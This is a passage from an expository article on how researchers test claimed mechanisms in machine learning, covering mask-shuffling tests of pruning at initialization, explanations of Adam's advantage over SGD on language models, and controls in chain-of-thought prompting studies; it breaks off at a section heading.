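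SNIP and SynFlow did outperform random pruning on ResNet-18. SNIP matched the unpruned network up to a sparsity of 89.3 percent and SynFlow up to 79 percent, while random pruning matched it only up to 20 percent. On ResNet-50, all the rules reduced accuracy from the unpruned network's 76.2 percent. With 60 percent of the connections removed, SNIP reached 73.9 percent and GraSP 73.4 percent. With 80 percent removed, SNIP reached 71.2 percent and GraSP 71.0 percent.

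Shuffling did not reduce the accuracy of networks pruned by any of the three rules, and new starting weights made no difference either. At very high sparsities, shuffling improved the accuracy of SynFlow on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18. SynFlow tends to remove every connection of some neurons. Once it removes a neuron's outgoing connections, fewer paths run through the incoming ones, so their scores fall and they are likely to be removed in the next round. At 96.5 percent sparsity, SynFlow left 69 percent of the neurons in ResNet-18 with no connections, and shuffling reduced this to 3.5 percent. SynFlow's choice of individual connections therefore seems to have lowered accuracy in this case.

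Pruning may leave some connections that no longer lead to the output, and shuffling might help by reconnecting some of them, so Frankle and colleagues counted the working connections. At the highest sparsity where pruning after training does not reduce accuracy, the shuffled networks had at most 0.26 percent more, which is too few to matter much.

Inverting the scores lowered accuracy for SNIP and SynFlow, so the scores contain useful information. Since shuffling did not lower accuracy, most of this information is probably about how many connections to remove from each layer. It is also possible that the lowest-scoring connections in a layer are worse than average, while the highest-scoring ones are no better than average. Inverting the scores separately within each layer would distinguish these two explanations.

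GraSP performed equally well when its scores were inverted, so that it kept the connections that supposedly reduce gradient flow the most instead of those that supposedly increase it the most. This is strong evidence against its explanation. Either gradient flow does not affect performance here, or the score fails to measure it. The second is plausible because the formula estimates the effect of a small change in the weights, while pruning removes most of them at once.

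### Random pruning with the right proportions

If only the proportion of connections kept in each layer matters, a random mask with good proportions should reproduce the gain. Su and colleagues tested this. They noticed that existing pruning rules keep a smaller share of the connections in deeper layers, and wrote a simple formula that does the same. In a ResNet with L layers, the share kept in layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except that the last layer always keeps 30 percent. They then chose which connections to keep within each layer at random. The table gives their test accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The unpruned network reached 94.62 percent.

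| Rule | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
| GraSP | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Random, smaller share kept in deeper layers | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Random, equal share kept in each layer | 91.78 | 90.06 | 86.52 |
| Random, larger share kept in deeper layers | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

At 98 percent sparsity, GraSP beat random pruning with equal shares by 2.69 points, and random pruning with the formula's proportions beat the same baseline by 2.58. The proportions alone can therefore produce nearly all of GraSP's gain. Reversing them left the ResNet at chance accuracy. In a VGG-19 at 95 percent sparsity, accuracy was 90.29 percent with the reversed proportions, 89.79 percent with equal shares, and 93.42 percent with the formula's proportions.

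On TinyImageNet with 98 percent of connections removed, the random masks beat GraSP by 4.5 points in the ResNet but lost to it by 1.2 points in the VGG. Su and colleagues also took the general shape of their formula from the scoring rules, so the rules did contain useful information, although a much simpler description could capture it.

Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, often matched the accuracy of the three more elaborate rules when applied to an untrained network. Standard initialization draws the weights of different layers with different variances, so deleting the smallest weights removes a larger share of some layers than of others. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same variance, magnitude pruning removed an equal share of each layer and lost its advantage over random pruning.

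Su and colleagues also tested whether the pruning rules use information about the task. They pruned networks with SNIP and GraSP using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the networks on the real data. These networks were as accurate as those pruned with real data. This contradicts the claim that SNIP identifies the connections relevant to a task, and is consistent with the competitive results of SynFlow, which prunes without data.

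### The same test after training

Shuffling the mask lowers accuracy when a network is pruned after training, so the intervention is not simply too weak to detect anything. When Frankle and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to a trained ResNet-20, the pruned network matched the full network's accuracy up to 73.8 percent sparsity. With a shuffled mask, it did so only up to 49 percent.

Su and colleagues found a similar loss from a milder change. They pruned a trained ResNet-32, shuffled the surviving weights within each layer without changing the mask, and retrained the network. At 95 percent sparsity, accuracy fell from 93.02 to 91.29 percent. This shows that the learned values matter, whereas shuffling the mask tests the choice of connections.

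When a network is pruned matters more than which pruning rule is used. Frankle and colleagues trained networks for a while before pruning them, then trained the pruned networks for a full schedule. On ResNet-20, magnitude pruning became sensitive to shuffling when applied after about 5,000 of roughly 62,600 training steps, and SNIP behaved very similarly. Both methods also produced more accurate networks when applied later. Random pruning did not, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

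The experiments thus refute the claim that SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow owe their advantage to which connections they keep within each layer of an untrained network, at least for these image classifiers and sparsities. They don't refute the claim that the rules set useful proportions of connections to remove from each layer. SynFlow's protection against layer collapse depends on those proportions, so shuffling within layers preserves it. Different proportions can also work about equally well. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30 percent of the connections in the early layers and GraSP more than 60 percent, yet less than a point separated the best and worst rules.

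Frankle and colleagues also looked for a setting where shuffling should lower accuracy. In a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, each first-layer connection comes from a particular pixel, so its position might matter more. Shuffling did lower accuracy for some pruning rules, but only at the highest sparsities, where accuracy was already falling steeply.

### Why shuffling does so little

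Frankle and colleagues did not identify why shuffling preserves accuracy. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, compared the distribution of the remaining weights in each layer before and after shuffling or reinitialization. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution must move, on average, to turn it into another. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the distance from the original pruned network was 0.015 after shuffling, 0.015 after reinitialization and 0.048 for random pruning. The other pruning rules gave a similar pattern. Singh and Liu suggest that shuffling preserves accuracy because it leaves these distributions almost unchanged, though they don't claim that this is a full explanation.

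The evidence is only a correlation. Random pruning changes both the proportion of connections kept in each layer and the distribution of the remaining weights, so either could be responsible for its lower accuracy. A better test would keep the proportions fixed and change the distribution, for instance by keeping only the smallest weights in each layer. The result also fits a simpler account, which is that the weights in a layer are independent random draws before training, and no connection has yet learned a distinct role.

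### From an experiment to a routine check

Frankle and colleagues urged researchers developing early pruning methods to run these tests on their own methods. Arora and Teuscher (2025) did so in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*. Their comparison of pruning methods lists whether each one passes the tests, alongside its accuracy and the computation it requires. Reviewers could require similar tests for other mechanism claims.

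Arora and Teuscher argue that the older rules fail because they score each connection separately and ignore how connections work together. Their method, Concrete Ticket Search, gives each connection a probability of being kept and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent, while the weights stay fixed. The main variant adjusts them to make the pruned network's outputs resemble the full network's. On CIFAR-10, it beat its shuffled and inverted versions in ResNet-20 and VGG-16, most clearly at high sparsity.

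The main version prunes ResNet-20 after 3,000 training steps, and this brief training might explain part of its sensitivity to shuffling. But Arora and Teuscher also tested a variant that prunes the untrained network to minimize the ordinary loss, and it too beat its shuffled, inverted and reinitialized versions. This suggests that some sets of connections are better than others even before training, and that the older scores failed to find the better ones.

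With 98.56 percent of ResNet-20's connections removed, the new method's main version reached 80.26 percent accuracy, compared with 70.18 for SynFlow, 67.73 for SNIP and 62.59 for GraSP. Lottery ticket rewinding, which repeatedly trains the network, prunes it and returns the surviving weights to early values, reached 80.90 percent but needed 3,058 passes through the data instead of 320. With 99.3 percent of connections removed, the new method reached 74.0 percent and rewinding 68.3. The new method was less accurate than rewinding when fewer connections were removed, where rewinding can match the full network.

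Arora and Teuscher also used the new search to look directly for masks with a large gradient. It found gradients orders of magnitude longer than GraSP did, but the resulting networks were still inaccurate, so GraSP's formula is not the only problem. Because these gradients were much longer than the original, the experiment does not show whether keeping the gradient near its original length would help.

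Passing the shuffling test shows only that the choice of connections matters. It does not confirm Arora and Teuscher's explanation that their method works by preserving the training dynamics of the full network. Searching for masks that minimize the ordinary loss, with no attempt to preserve the dynamics, also gave some of the best results. Matching the full network's gradients, the most direct attempt to preserve its dynamics, did poorly, which Arora and Teuscher attribute to noise. On ResNet-20, masks from lottery ticket rewinding were less similar to the full network than those from every other method except random pruning, by nearly all the measures, even at sparsities where the rewinding masks were the most accurate.

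## Adam against plain gradient descent: removing the noise and creating rare classes

Adding noise and shuffling masks both modify the system that contains the change. Researchers can also leave that system alone and alter its circumstances, by removing a condition that the claimed mechanism depends on or by creating that condition where it was absent. They have done both to find out why Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent. Adam is an *optimizer*, a rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

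The ordinary training step on a random batch of examples is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With gradient g and learning rate η, it changes each weight w as follows:

w ← w − η · g

Most users add *momentum*, which replaces g with a running total of past gradients that gives older ones less weight. Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2015, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

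m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. The usual version also corrects both averages for having started at zero. *Sign descent* is simpler and uses only the direction of each gradient:

w ← w − η · sign(g)

Adam becomes sign descent when β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, because m/√v is then g/|g|. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.01, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Sign descent moves both by the learning rate η, and Adam does nearly the same.

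Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) found in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* that SGD trained the language model BERT much more slowly than Adam, even after extensive tuning. On ImageNet photographs, however, SGD with momentum did better than Adam. A full explanation of Adam's advantage has to account for both results.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole dataset. They froze an untrained network, ran through the data and recorded the size of the noise for each batch. The sizes clustered around their mean for an image classifier, but for BERT some were many times larger than the rest, and the estimated variance had not settled even after almost ten million samples. They call noise *heavy-tailed* when its variance is infinite, and argue that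 a very large but finite variance has similar effects.

SGD is vulnerable to such noise because it moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so one extreme batch can undo a lot of progress. For example, if the loss is x²/2, the true gradient is x, and with added noise ξ and learning rate η, one step takes x to (1 − η)x − ηξ. The expected square of the new x contains the term η²E[ξ²], which is infinite if ξ has infinite variance, however small η is. Adam divides m by √v, and an enormous gradient raises both. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, such a gradient moves the weight by only about 3.2η in that step, however large the gradient is.

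The paper calls heavy-tailed noise "one cause" of SGD's poor performance. It proves that *clipping*, which shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold, restores convergence under such noise. In practice, clipping sped up SGD but did not close the gap to Adam. A method that clips each weight's gradient separately beat Adam on BERT. However, if every entry of a gradient exceeds its threshold, clipping each one leaves little more than its sign. The method could therefore have succeeded because it tolerates noise or because it moves in a direction closer to sign descent's.

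### Training without the noise

The noise comes only from leaving examples out of a batch, so it shrinks as batches grow and is zero when every batch contains the whole dataset (*full-batch* training). If Adam's tolerance of this noise is the main cause of the gap, the gap should shrink as batches grow and mostly disappear in full-batch training. Full-batch training is therefore a predicted failure case, in the sense used for the filter example.

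In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on three language tasks and two image tasks. They first confirmed that the noise had heavier tails on the language tasks. They then trained with five batch sizes per task, the largest containing at least 99.5 percent of the data, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size.

A full-batch run processes far more data per step, so it can afford fewer steps. On PTB, a standard collection of English text, the longest run took 165,900 steps with the smallest batch and 3,200 with the full batch. To separate the effect of noise from the effect of training length, Kunstner and colleagues also compared the optimizers after more similar numbers of steps:

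| Language task | Smallest batch | Steps | Full batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB, predicting the next word | 16 | 3,320 | 26,520 | 3,200 |
| WikiText-2, predicting the next word | 20 | 815 | 16,240 | 320 |
| SQuAD, answering questions | 32 | 2,741 | 87,680 | 60 |

On the language tasks, the gap between Adam and SGD grew with batch size and was largest in full batch. SGD's loss followed almost the same path over the steps whatever the batch size, so noise was not slowing it down. Adam reached a similar or lower loss in fewer steps when the batches were larger. The paper plots the final losses without listing them, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

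The comparison on PTB is the most convincing because the step counts nearly match. Training on SQuAD lasted only sixty steps, which is weak evidence about normal training. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, left some randomness in the two next-word tasks, but Adam kept its lead when Kunstner and colleagues disabled it. On CIFAR-10, SGD benefited from larger batches as much as Adam did, which they tentatively attribute to the batch normalization in that network.

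The gap can therefore occur without noise. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) cites the result as evidence that noise may not be the full explanation. Kunstner and colleagues found that the gap is narrower in small, noisy batches than in full batch. This counts against the 2019 claim that noise is "one cause", because the gap should be wider in small batches if noise adds to a gap that something else produces.

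### Sign descent as a substitute

If Adam's advantage does not come from tolerating noise, it must come from something that also works on exact gradients. One possible explanation is that Adam moves all weights by similar amounts, even when their gradients differ greatly in size. Sign descent does this too, but without the running average of squared gradients, so comparing it with plain gradient descent can test whether similar-sized updates are enough to produce the advantage.

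In full-batch training, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, and on some tasks it beat Adam. Kunstner and colleagues also tried normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its length and so changes the size of each step but not its direction. In full batch, this helped less than sign descent, so the benefit seems to depend on treating each weight separately.

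Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. They trained a language model with large batches, taking the direction of each step from either Adam or SGD and its length from the other. Adam's direction with SGD's length did about as well as Adam, while the reverse combination did about as badly as SGD.

Sign descent performed poorly with small batches, sometimes worse than SGD. Adam did better than sign descent with these batches, so its averaging probably helps it cope with noise. But the averaging corrects a weakness of sign descent that SGD does not have.

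Because sign descent is a special case of Adam, the experiment shows which part of Adam is enough to produce most of the gain. It doesn't show which property of language makes equal-sized steps so useful. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the two methods may indicate how Adam outperforms SGD but not why.

### Rare words

A year later, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed an answer in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. Predicting the next token is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in the vocabulary. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Most tokens are therefore rare, but together the rare ones make up a large share of text. Standard image datasets, by contrast, have roughly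 equal numbers of pictures in each class.

A simplified model shows why this might slow SGD. Let each class k have one weight w_k and a frequency π_k, and let the total loss be the sum of π_k · w_k²/2. After t steps of gradient descent,

w_k = (1 − ηπ_k)^t × its starting value

If one token fills 10 percent of positions and another fills 0.01 percent, gradient descent with a learning rate of 10 brings the common token's weight to zero in a single step. The rare token's weight shrinks by only 0.1 percent per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate above 20 would make the common token's weight diverge. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed because a token's frequency, π_k, does not affect the sign of the gradient.

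Kunstner and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Adam lowered the loss on all ten, but SGD made little or no progress on the rarest. After 15,000 steps, SGD's loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. This is only a correlation, since rare tokens may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

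### Creating rare classes in images

The 2024 study tested whether imbalance causes the gap by creating imbalance in image data, where SGD normally does well. It started with MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images each, and added copies of the images with a small barcode in one corner. Each combination of digit and barcode became a new class with five images, giving 10,240 rare classes that together made up about half of the combined dataset. The study trained a small convolutional network on the full batch, so there was no sampling noise.

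| Training images | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits, 10 classes | Loss falls to about zero | Loss falls to about zero |
| Barcoded digits only, 10,240 classes | Negligible error within 200 steps | The same, slightly faster |
| Both together | Almost no progress on the barcoded half | Progress on both halves |

Training on the barcoded digits alone serves as a disturbance control. These digits have the same barcodes, almost the same number of classes and the same five images per class as the rare half of the combined set, yet gradient descent learns them easily. In the simplified model, this is because a large learning rate can compensate when every class is equally rare. The same rate makes training unstable when common classes are also present, so gradient descent is slow because the classes differ in frequency.

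Kunstner and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, using two subsets of ImageNet with about 10,000 images each. One had ten images per class, and in the other the number of images in the kth class was proportional to 1/k. SGD and Adam trained a ResNet about equally well on the uniform subset, but Adam did clearly better on the imbalanced one. The result was similar for a vision transformer, which has the same kind of architecture as a language model.

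They also tried to help SGD with rare words by giving errors on rare classes more weight in the loss. Multiplying the loss of class k by 1/√π_k consistently improved SGD. The stronger factor 1/π_k, which would cancel the imbalance completely, did not help on some problems. Reweighting also changes the loss being minimized, so its failure in those cases is weak evidence against the explanation.

Whether class imbalance slows gradient descent also depends on the inputs. In the paper's linear model, heavy-tailed classes slowed gradient descent when the inputs pointed in broadly similar directions, but not when they were nearly perpendicular. The model can learn perpendicular examples independently, so how fast it learns each one doesn't depend on how many others share its class. Kunstner and colleagues say explicitly that imbalance is not the only reason for Adam's advantage.

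### The dependence on batch size

Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD trains a language model well. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. The table gives the *perplexity* on new text, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty about the next token.

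| Sequences per batch | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

The gap between Adam and SGD was 37 points with the largest batch and 2 points with the smallest. With still smaller batches and long training, SGD beat Adam in models with up to a billion parameters. The 2023 experiments found a wide gap even in small batches, but they fixed momentum at 0.9. In these experiments, SGD did best with a momentum of 0.98 at the two smaller batch sizes.

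Neither noise nor token imbalance easily explains these results. Noise is greatest in the smallest batches, where SGD did best. The imbalance between common and rare tokens was much the same in batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences, but SGD did especially poorly on rare tokens only at 1,024. Srećković and colleagues conclude that imbalance alone does not imply a gap between Adam and SGD.

The rare-word explanation, under which SGD does learn rare words but slowly, can account for part of this. With a fixed amount of text, a batch size of 64 allows 16 times as many steps as a batch size of 1,024. Adam made up for the lost steps with a learning rate five times as high, but SGD's best learning rate was 0.5 at both batch sizes, as one would expect if the common words limit how far SGD can go in one step. Consistent with this, SGD caught up at larger batch sizes when Srećković and colleagues gave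 it more steps.

They also offer an explanation in which noise slows sign-based methods instead of SGD. SGD's average step is the true gradient times η, whatever the batch size. Sign descent's average step depends on how often the batch gives the correct sign. For a weight with true gradient G and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ per example, a batch of B examples gives

average sign = erf( √(B/2) · G/σ )

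where erf is a function that rises almost linearly from 0 and levels off at 1. If G is a tenth of σ, the average is 0.08 for a batch of one and 0.68 for a batch of 100. Sign descent then makes 8.6 times as much progress per step, while SGD's average progress stays the same. If Adam behaves similarly, as the full-batch experiments suggest, this would explain why its lead grows with batch size. It does not explain why SGD is so slow on language in the first place.

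Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found the same pattern in batches from 1 to 4,096 sequences. Four optimizers reached similar losses in the smallest batches, where even SGD without momentum was competitive, and their losses differed more as batches grew. They also show how easily a comparison can disadvantage Adam. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient loses half its influence on v in about 14 steps. With one sequence per batch, those steps cover 1/512 as much text as they do with 512 sequences per batch. To average over the same amount of text, β₂ must be 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999.

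Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 in their main comparison and in the runs with the largest models. Their finding that the gap between Adam and SGD narrows at small batch sizes is solid, since Marek and colleagues confirm it with a rescaled β₂. Their finding that SGD overtakes Adam is less certain, because a better β₂ might have improved Adam's results.

### A gap without rare classes

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the 2019 paper, is the broadest comparison so far. It covers language, images, genomes and molecules, with the learning rate and momentum tuned throughout.

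Adam can outperform SGD even without the rare classes that the rare-word explanation depends on. A GPT-style model learned to predict the next letter of the human genome, with a vocabulary of five tokens: the four bases and a symbol for unsequenced positions. The four bases are almost equally common, yet SGD's final loss was 0.127 (about 11 percent) higher than Adam's. On a task with no classes, predicting a numerical property of molecules, SGD's final error was about 20 percent higher than Adam's.

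Zhang and colleagues also found that SGD does not always do much worse than Adam on heavy-tailed classes. They reproduced the 2024 result for a vision transformer on imbalanced ImageNet, where SGD's loss was 0.183 higher than Adam's. After they modernized the network and added gradient clipping, the difference fell to 0.012. They made these changes together, so the result does not show which one mattered. On ImageNet21K, a much larger dataset whose 19,167 classes are also heavy-tailed, SGD beat Adam by about 12 percent in a vision transformer. This contradicts the 2024 paper's statement that "Adam consistently outperforms SGD under heavy-tailed class imbalance".

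Changing the architecture can reverse the result even when the data stay the same. On ImageNet21K, SGD's loss was 13 percent lower than Adam's in a standard ResNet. Zhang and colleagues then replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which reduced SGD's lead to 7 percent. Switching to a smoother activation function made the two optimizers almost equal, and a different type of convolution put Adam 12 percent ahead.

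Most of the settings have a *crossover* batch size, below which SGD does better and above which Adam does. It is much larger for images than for text. The exceptions are the genome, where Adam won at every batch size, even one, and a ResNet on ImageNet21K, where SGD still won at a batch size of 65,536.

Zhang and colleagues derive a crossover between SGD and Adam from theoretical limits on how slowly the two kinds of optimizer can converge. Depending on the shape of the loss surface and the amount of noise, their model allows either optimizer to do better at every batch size, or SGD to do better with small batches and Adam with large ones. It rules out only the reverse crossover, so its agreement with the experiments is weak support. A stronger test would be to measure the loss surface's shape and the noise in a new network, predict the crossover batch size, and only then train the network.

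### When several causes can produce the same gap

The barcode experiment came out as predicted and remains good evidence that imbalance can slow gradient descent. But creating a cause in one system and seeing the expected effect doesn't establish that the same cause produces the effect in another system. Something else produces a gap on the genome, and it may also contribute to the gap in language models. To attribute that gap to rare words, researchers have to intervene on language models.

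Removing a condition can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose that two features of a dataset each force SGD to use a tenth of the learning rate it could otherwise use, and that having both is no worse than having one. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would see no change in the gap between SGD and Adam, and would wrongly conclude that neither feature contributes to it. The full-batch experiment on its own is open to this objection. The small-batch results answer much of it, because SGD comes close to Adam there with the noise present.

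Zhang and colleagues used Adam for some layers of a GPT model and SGD for the rest. Their experiment may be the best evidence on how much rare words contribute to the gap between Adam and SGD in language models. According to the rare-word explanation, the main difficulty is in the *output head*, the model's last layer, which has a separate set of weights for each token. Using Adam only for the output head closed 69 percent of the gap, compared with 33 percent for the embedding layer, which converts each input token into numbers, and about 11 percent for the normalization layers.

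These shares add up to 113 percent, but using Adam in all three places closed only 88 percent of the gap. The contributions overlap, so no layer has a fixed share of its own. The same is probably true of the causes, so a statement such as "rare words account for 69 percent of Adam's advantage" would need to specify the model, the batch size and which other causes were present.

The result for the output head could also mean that the head needs Adam for reasons unrelated to rare words. Repeating the experiment on the genome model would help distinguish the two explanations, because its five tokens are almost equally common. If the head needs Adam because of rare words, using Adam only in the head should close much less of the gap in that model.

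## Chain-of-thought prompting: replacing the reasoning text with something else

The paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting also tested its own explanation of the method, whereas outside researchers ran most of the tests in the three previous cases. Other groups have since run similar tests on newer models, and some of the results have reversed.

A *prompt* is the text given to a language model. It often contains a few example questions with answers, followed by a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a worked solution before the answer in each example. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard prompt gives only the total, 11. The new prompt first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, a large model writes similar steps before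 answering the new question.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model from 17.9 to 56.9 percent and that of GPT-3 from 15.6 to 46.9 percent. Most of the smaller models gained little or did worse, and the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

The proposed explanation for chain-of-thought prompting is that the model solves one part of the problem, writes down the result and uses it in the next part. M is therefore the content of the steps that the model itself writes. But the prompt also changes other things that could improve the answer. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), so a longer response gives it more computation before the answer, whatever the text says. The worked examples may also help it retrieve relevant knowledge. Or it may be imitating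 the format of a careful solution, which usually ended in a correct answer in its training data.

If the model solves problems by working through the written steps, the prompt should add little on problems that have only one step. Wei and colleagues reported that it raised the accuracy of Google's LaMDA 137B from 73.2 to 76.2 percent on problems with a single operation and from 7.6 to 44.9 percent on problems with several. PaLM 540B stayed at 94.1 percent on the single-operation problems, where it had little room to improve, so the LaMDA result is more informative. That result fits the claim, but it also fits the rival explanation that the prompt helps by giving the model more computation, because harder problems may need more calculation.

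### Three controls in the original paper

Wei and colleagues wrote three alternative prompts, each keeping only part of the original change. The table gives LaMDA 137B's accuracy in percent. The first four columns are mathematics benchmarks. The last two are tasks in which the model has to join the last letters of two words and work out whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it, respectively.

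| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

The equation-only prompt tests whether writing an equation is enough without the words. The equation alone produced 78 percent of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on SVAMP, 89 percent on ASDiv, about half on MAWPS and none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step. One question asks for the total score of a table tennis player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 percent more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and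 answered 6, but reached the correct answer, 9, when it wrote the steps in words.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation alone by having the model write a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning. Its accuracy stayed within two points of its accuracy with the standard prompt on all six tasks in the table. On a separate task, where PaLM planned a robot's actions, the dots lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 74.2 percent. Wei and colleagues conclude that extra computation by itself does not explain the gain. However, they matched the number of dots to the number of characters in the equation, not to the length of the worked solution. Tokenizers often combine several dots into one token, so the dots may have added much less computation than the reasoning did.

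Placing the reasoning after the answer tests whether the worked examples help just by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge. The model still reads the same examples, but it has to answer before writing any steps. Accuracy again stayed near the baseline, so reading the examples is not enough. This also counts against the idea that examples improve answers just by looking careful. But the control does not test whether writing the steps helps the model recall facts. For instance, writing down the density of a pear may help the model decide whether a pear floats. This limitation matters less for school arithmetic, which requires few facts.

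Wei and colleagues also tested examples written in different styles. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent with solutions by two other writers, and 11.1 percent with deliberately terse solutions, so the gain doesn't depend on one writer's phrasing. But all these solutions were valid, so the comparison cannot show whether the reasoning has to be valid or only look valid.

### Invalid reasoning in the examples

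In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the solutions in the prompt by hand so that the steps no longer led to the answer, but left the answers correct. In one example, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that one sister has 10 more than the other, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

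The main experiments used a version of GPT-3 and 800 questions from GSM8K:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning about the right problem | 39.5 |
| Valid reasoning with its parts shuffled | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about a different problem | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that invalid examples preserve 80 to 90 percent of the performance. That figure compares raw scores, which include the baseline score of 15.4. Invalid examples preserve 24.1 points of the 33.1-point gain over that baseline, or 73 percent.

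Wang and colleagues also read what the model wrote and found that when it answered correctly after invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid. The intervention corrupted the examples but left the model's own reasoning largely intact, so the result doesn't show that the content of that reasoning hardly matters. Instead, the examples seem to show the model what kind of text to write, and the model can already fill that text with sound reasoning.

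When the reasoning in the examples was about a different problem, accuracy fell below the baseline, and the model wrote irrelevant reasoning of its own in 15 of the 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues inspected. This supports the claim that the content of the reasoning matters, although irrelevant text might also distract a model that could have answered correctly without it. However, none of the alterations had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained directly on worked solutions to both kinds of task in the study.

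### Altering the model's own reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered reasoning that the model itself had written. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question. In one experiment they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In another they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

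The table shows four of the benchmarks. In the last two columns, 0 means the alteration never changed the model's answer, and higher numbers mean it changed the answer more often.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
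| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Within one model, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions, the two ARC benchmarks and OpenBookQA.

A model can also depend on its reasoning without gaining much accuracy from it. LogiQA ranked second in both tests of dependence, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point. The reasoning may have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Counting changed answers therefore cannot by itself explain a gain in accuracy.

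Another difficulty with corrupted reasoning is that a chain usually ends by stating its answer, so the model may copy the last line and ignore the calculation. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the altered reasoning ends by naming choice C, and the model answers C. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes two tests for this confound. One deletes the closing statement and leaves the steps intact. The other keeps 500 sets of correct steps but ends each with a wrong answer, so the model must follow either the steps or the last line.

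Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with *filler tokens*, each made of three periods, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had sampled for the question. This matched the computation of the original reasoning more closely than the dots used in 2022. Filler did not raise accuracy on any benchmark and lowered it slightly on some. But most of the evidence comes from AQuA, the only benchmark where reasoning had added more than 5 points. The blog post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported similar null results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

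### What filler tokens could do

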